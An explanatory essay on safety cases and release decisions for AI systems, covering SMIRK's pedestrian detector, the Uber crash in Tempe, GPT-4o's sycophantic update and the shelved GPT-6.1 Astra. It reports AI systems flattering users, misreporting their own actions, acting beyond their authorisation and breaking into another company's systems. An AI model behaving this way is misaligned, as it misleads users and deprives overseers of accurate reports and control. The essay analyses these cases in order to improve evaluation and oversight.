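They derived numerical requirements from this. For example, the recogniser must detect 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres and locate them to within 50 centimetres. The team took the 93 percent from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that SMIRK could reach it. The figure therefore reflects what was feasible, and nobody calculated how many injuries it would permit.

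SMIRK must also recognise upright pedestrians regardless of their pose, size or appearance, but these requirements have no numerical targets. The requirements do not cover people sitting or lying on the road.

The data requirements fall under four headings:

- Relevant: the images must show the road as the car's own camera would, in the conditions the system is meant for.
- Complete: they must include every kind of pedestrian in the simulator, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h.
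- Balanced: they must represent both sexes and different ages fairly.
- Accurate: each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10 percent larger than necessary in any direction.

The simulator had eight human figures, and the team filmed each in 616 situations. They used three figures for training, two for their own tests and three for the final verification, so the model was verified on figures it hadn't been trained on. Engineers from a company that hadn't taken part in training the model led the verification. They also added cubes and pyramids, for which the car must not brake.

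### SMIRK's results

These are the main results on the 208,884 verification images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False reports per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

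(The detection rates divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian. With the filter, recall within 80 metres is about 98 percent.)

The detector alone made too many false reports. Its developers had set its confidence threshold to just meet the limit for false reports on the development data, and it exceeded that limit on new shapes and new people. The filter fixed this by rejecting every cube and pyramid.

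Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, but this depends on which version of the last requirement applies. Their list of requirements allows 1 percent of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss. Their results use a limit of 3 percent, and the article doesn't explain the difference. With its filter, SMIRK passes only at the 3 percent limit. Without the filter, it would pass at either limit but fail the requirement on false reports. SMIRK therefore doesn't meet every requirement as first written, with or without the filter. The 3 percent may be a slip or a deliberate revision, and a real assessor would have to find out which before signing.

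The verification also scored slices of the data. This table gives recall for some of them:

| Slice | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Partly outside the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Men | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Women | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Children | 93.9% | 93.6% |

The figure for children is low because distant children cover only a few pixels. SMIRK found 99.4 percent of children within 80 metres. The figure for people partly outside the image is a more serious weakness, since somebody stepping in from the side may be about to cross. It didn't count as a failure because no requirement set a minimum for that slice.

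The drop for men reflects results for a single figure, a construction worker, who was the only man among the verification figures. Adding the filter caused 2,762 new misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of him. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the filter probably rejected him because he looked different from them. A filter meant to reject strange objects can therefore also reject unusual people. SMIRK also treats anything it has rejected once as a false alarm from then on, so a single wrong rejection can prevent it from braking for that person at all. The article's log of known errors covers children and partly visible people but not the construction worker, so outsiders can find this problem only because the team published the counts.

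The team then tested the whole system. They chose 25 situations with a pedestrian from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant child, occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, and did so again when the team varied the numbers slightly. It never braked for a shape. In two of the 25 tests, the car still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 metres away. In one, braking had reduced the speed from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second by impact. Both tests counted as passes because they only required the car to start braking.

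Borg and colleagues are frank about most of the limits. Apart from the clouds, hardly anything in the simulated scenes varies unless somebody programs it, so SMIRK has been exposed to few objects that could be mistaken for a person. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The filter couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. They haven't analysed how far the case would apply to a real car. The 208,884 images show only three people, so they provide little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to anyone else.

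Even so, the case needed 34 separate documents and data sets for one component on an empty road. This documentation lets an outsider find the conflicting limits and the missing construction worker.

### Release in stages

A developer can learn from real use before anybody depends on the system. In shadow running, the new version receives the same inputs as the system in use, but nothing acts on its outputs. For example, a new detector can run in cars that people are driving, and engineers can examine every moment when it would have triggered the brakes but the driver didn't brake. Its mistakes harm nobody, but engineers can't see how other road users would have reacted to them. Shadow running an assistant works for single answers but much less well for conversations, because the user replies only to the old version.

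Next, the developer can let a small group use the system. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, a new version gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000, and customers take two days to report it. If everybody has the new version, about 200 dangerous answers will have gone out before the first report arrives. If 1 percent of customers have it, about two will have. But the small group would encounter a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers only about once every 100 days, so a short trial won't find it.

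In a comparison test, often called an A/B test, the developer assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of satisfied users from 80 to 81 percent, the developer needs about 25,000 users in each group. The result covers only what the developer chose to measure.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers was to have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI had earlier slowed the release to add safety tests, after finding that those abilities could reach a level defined as "critical" in its own rules. The threshold, set in advance, led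 to more precautions but did not rule out release. A gap of a few days between stages can reveal only problems that show up quickly.

After release, developers need to watch for failures that testing missed. They can read a random sample of outputs every week, track complaints, and decide beforehand what result would make them switch back to the previous system. The trigger shouldn't be too sensitive, because daily checks produce false alarms, just as testing many slices of the data does, and people soon learn to ignore the alarms.

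Withdrawing a system requires a working earlier version to return to, and sometimes withdrawal is impossible. In 2025 OpenAI delayed a model that anyone would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The weights are the model's adjustable numbers, and anyone with a copy can keep running the model. A developer planning such a release can't count on correcting mistakes later, so it needs stronger evidence before the release.

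### Tempe, March 2018

The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe was crossing the road at 9:58 in the evening, away from any crosswalk. According to the investigators' case page, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and street lamps lit it. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

Uber's developers had made no provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, for example between "vehicle" and "other", and so couldn't predict where she was going. *Blind Spot*, an article on the investigation, explains that each new label reset the tracking, so the software lost the record of her movement towards the car's lane. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

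Even then the car didn't brake hard. *Blind Spot* reports that the developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because both were known to behave erratically. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs about 23 to stop, so immediate full braking would probably have made the impact much slower.

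Uber had therefore removed one of SMIRK's two hazards, ghost braking, but made the other worse and relied on the safety driver to compensate. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reports. The developers had evidence that the emergency functions caused trouble, but none that one person with little to do for hours would keep watching the road, and this driver didn't. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers who rely on a person as a fallback to consider this risk, since people tend to trust automation too much. SMIRK's rating of missed pedestrians as easy to control also assumes that the driver is watching the road, though a SMIRK driver would at least be steering.

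A safety case would have required somebody to write down a claim about people who cross away from crosswalks and then notice that nothing supported it, although it wouldn't have made the software recognise the pedestrian. Fortune reports that the Uber unit had neither a formal safety plan nor a separate safety division.

Uber later changed its software extensively. It told the investigators that the new version would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. That shows the company repaired a known failure, but it is much weaker evidence about how the software would handle situations nobody had yet met. A letter from the regulator, NHTSA (2020), responds to the investigators' recommendations, including one on requirements for companies that test automated vehicles.

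### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o was almost the opposite of Uber's, since OpenAI reviewed the model using several kinds of evidence and most of it was favourable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the model on fixed sets of questions, had experts try it by hand, checked it for safety, and then ran an A/B test with a small number of users.

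The update did well on the fixed questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' vague unease, and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

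No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. The company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. Nobody had turned this partial specification into a condition for release.

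The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, and the A/B test included the same kind of rating among its measures. A model trained on such ratings will tend to score well on them, so the good result gave little reason to think the testers were wrong.

OpenAI says in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that it's a brave idea and regret the answer three months later, but an A/B test that ends after a few days will record only their initial reaction.

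Monitoring worked, in that OpenAI noticed the fault within days and could still return to an earlier version. But the company had gone from a small test to full release, with some 500 million weekly users, in about a day. If it had released the new version to 1 percent of them for a week in between, it would have reached five million people, surely enough for complaints about flattery to appear.

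OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give manual testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even if it could measure them only roughly and the A/B tests looked good.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. It had planned to release Astra in October as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

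Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop halfway. The same persistence may have led it to use outside tools and services without asking, even when this could be unsafe. If OpenAI had judged the new version by its share of completed tasks, it would have looked like progress. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for reporting on its work.

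The news reports include no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI had set the pass mark in advance. They also can't tell how often the behaviour would have occurred in ordinary use. Even insiders find that hard to estimate when a model misreports its own actions, because they have to check records of what it did instead of relying on its account.

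The decision may show that OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o. It fits the 2025 promise, and OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use. But the company was also under much more pressure to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and it had paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. One cautious decision under that pressure doesn't show what OpenAI would do in a quieter year with a competitor close behind.

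Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, and use training that rewards the right behaviour. The plan is reasonable, but if the training targets the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, OpenAI will need new tests to find out whether the behaviour has really changed.

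### Thresholds or judgement

The main reason to fix a threshold in advance is that developers may lower their standards as the launch approaches. By the time results arrive, they have spent months on the system and want to release it. A fixed threshold also lets outsiders check whether the system met it.

A threshold applies only to what someone thought to measure. OpenAI had no threshold for flattery, and SMIRK had none for people at the edge of the image. Thresholds also give developers a target. The setting that just met SMIRK's limit on false reports during development failed to meet it on new images, although nobody had tried to cheat. An exact number can also have a weak basis, as SMIRK's 93 percent does.

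Expert testers can notice problems that no measure covers, as they did with GPT-4o, but their unease should not always decide whether to release. People remember the warning that proved right and forget the false alarms. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, of which five are seriously flawed, and its testers doubt four of those five and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. These are good testers, but only 4 of their 23 warnings are justified. Blocking every update they doubted would hold back 19 good ones, while ignoring their doubts would release four bad ones that the company could have caught.

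When testers have a vague doubt about a model, it is better to delay the release for a few days and look for the cause. The testers can collect the answers that bothered them and describe what these have in common, and somebody can then build a test for it. For GPT-4o, a few hundred conversations in which the user proposes something foolish might have been enough. The delay would have done OpenAI little harm, because people already had a working model.

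Judgement is also hard to audit. If a tester says that a model feels wrong and a manager says that it feels fine, nobody can prove either of them mistaken. To help with this, companies can have testers write down their concerns, with examples and a rough probability of serious trouble, before they see the measured results. After a few dozen releases, the company can check whose warnings were worth heeding. It can do this only for updates it released, because when it blocks one, nobody finds out whether the harm would have happened. The record will therefore contain far more wrongful releases than wrongful refusals.

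For systems that can do serious harm, it makes sense to let people block a release that meets every threshold, but not approve one that fails any. Someone might object that this makes delay more likely in every decision, and that delay can lead to deaths when the new system is safer than what it replaces. That is a fair reason to avoid setting thresholds too high and to set deadlines for investigating doubts, but a weaker reason to let managers overrule a failed test the day before launch. If a threshold turns out to be wrong, the developers can change it, publish the reason, and test the system again on new data.

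### Who should decide

The people who build a system know most about it and usually gain most from its release. A company can therefore give the final tests to people who didn't train the model and don't report to those who did. SMIRK's team brought in engineers from another company for the verification, but the article's first three authors concluded among themselves that the main system tests had passed. The industrial partners were also reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, so the published record largely leaves out who contributed what. That does little harm with a simulator, but the safety case for a car on the road should name the person who accepted the remaining risk.

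Engineers have no special authority over how much risk is acceptable, because that isn't a technical question. Lawmakers set the standard for automated cars because the cars put pedestrians at risk, and pedestrians, unlike passengers, have no say in the matter. A retailer is better placed than the model's developer to set the standard for its own AI assistant, because it knows what customers ask and bears the consequences of the assistant's mistakes. Whether the evidence meets the standard is a technical question, which independent specialists can answer if they have access to the system and can choose their own tests. If they see only the developer's scores, they can check little more than whether the scores were calculated correctly.

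Some officials want outsiders to have a say even earlier. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. But outside reviewers know the system less well and may take months. They may also refuse too often, because they get blamed much more for harmful releases than for delaying useful systems. An attentive reviewer inside Uber could have asked about pedestrians outside crosswalks just as well as a regulator could, but a company can overrule or dismiss an inside reviewer.

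Withdrawing a system should require less authority than releasing it. If the previous version still works, withdrawing the new one by mistake deprives users of a better product for a few days, while delaying a necessary withdrawal may expose millions of people to a fault. The engineer on duty should therefore be able to restore the previous version without asking the managers who approved the launch, and explain the reasons afterwards.
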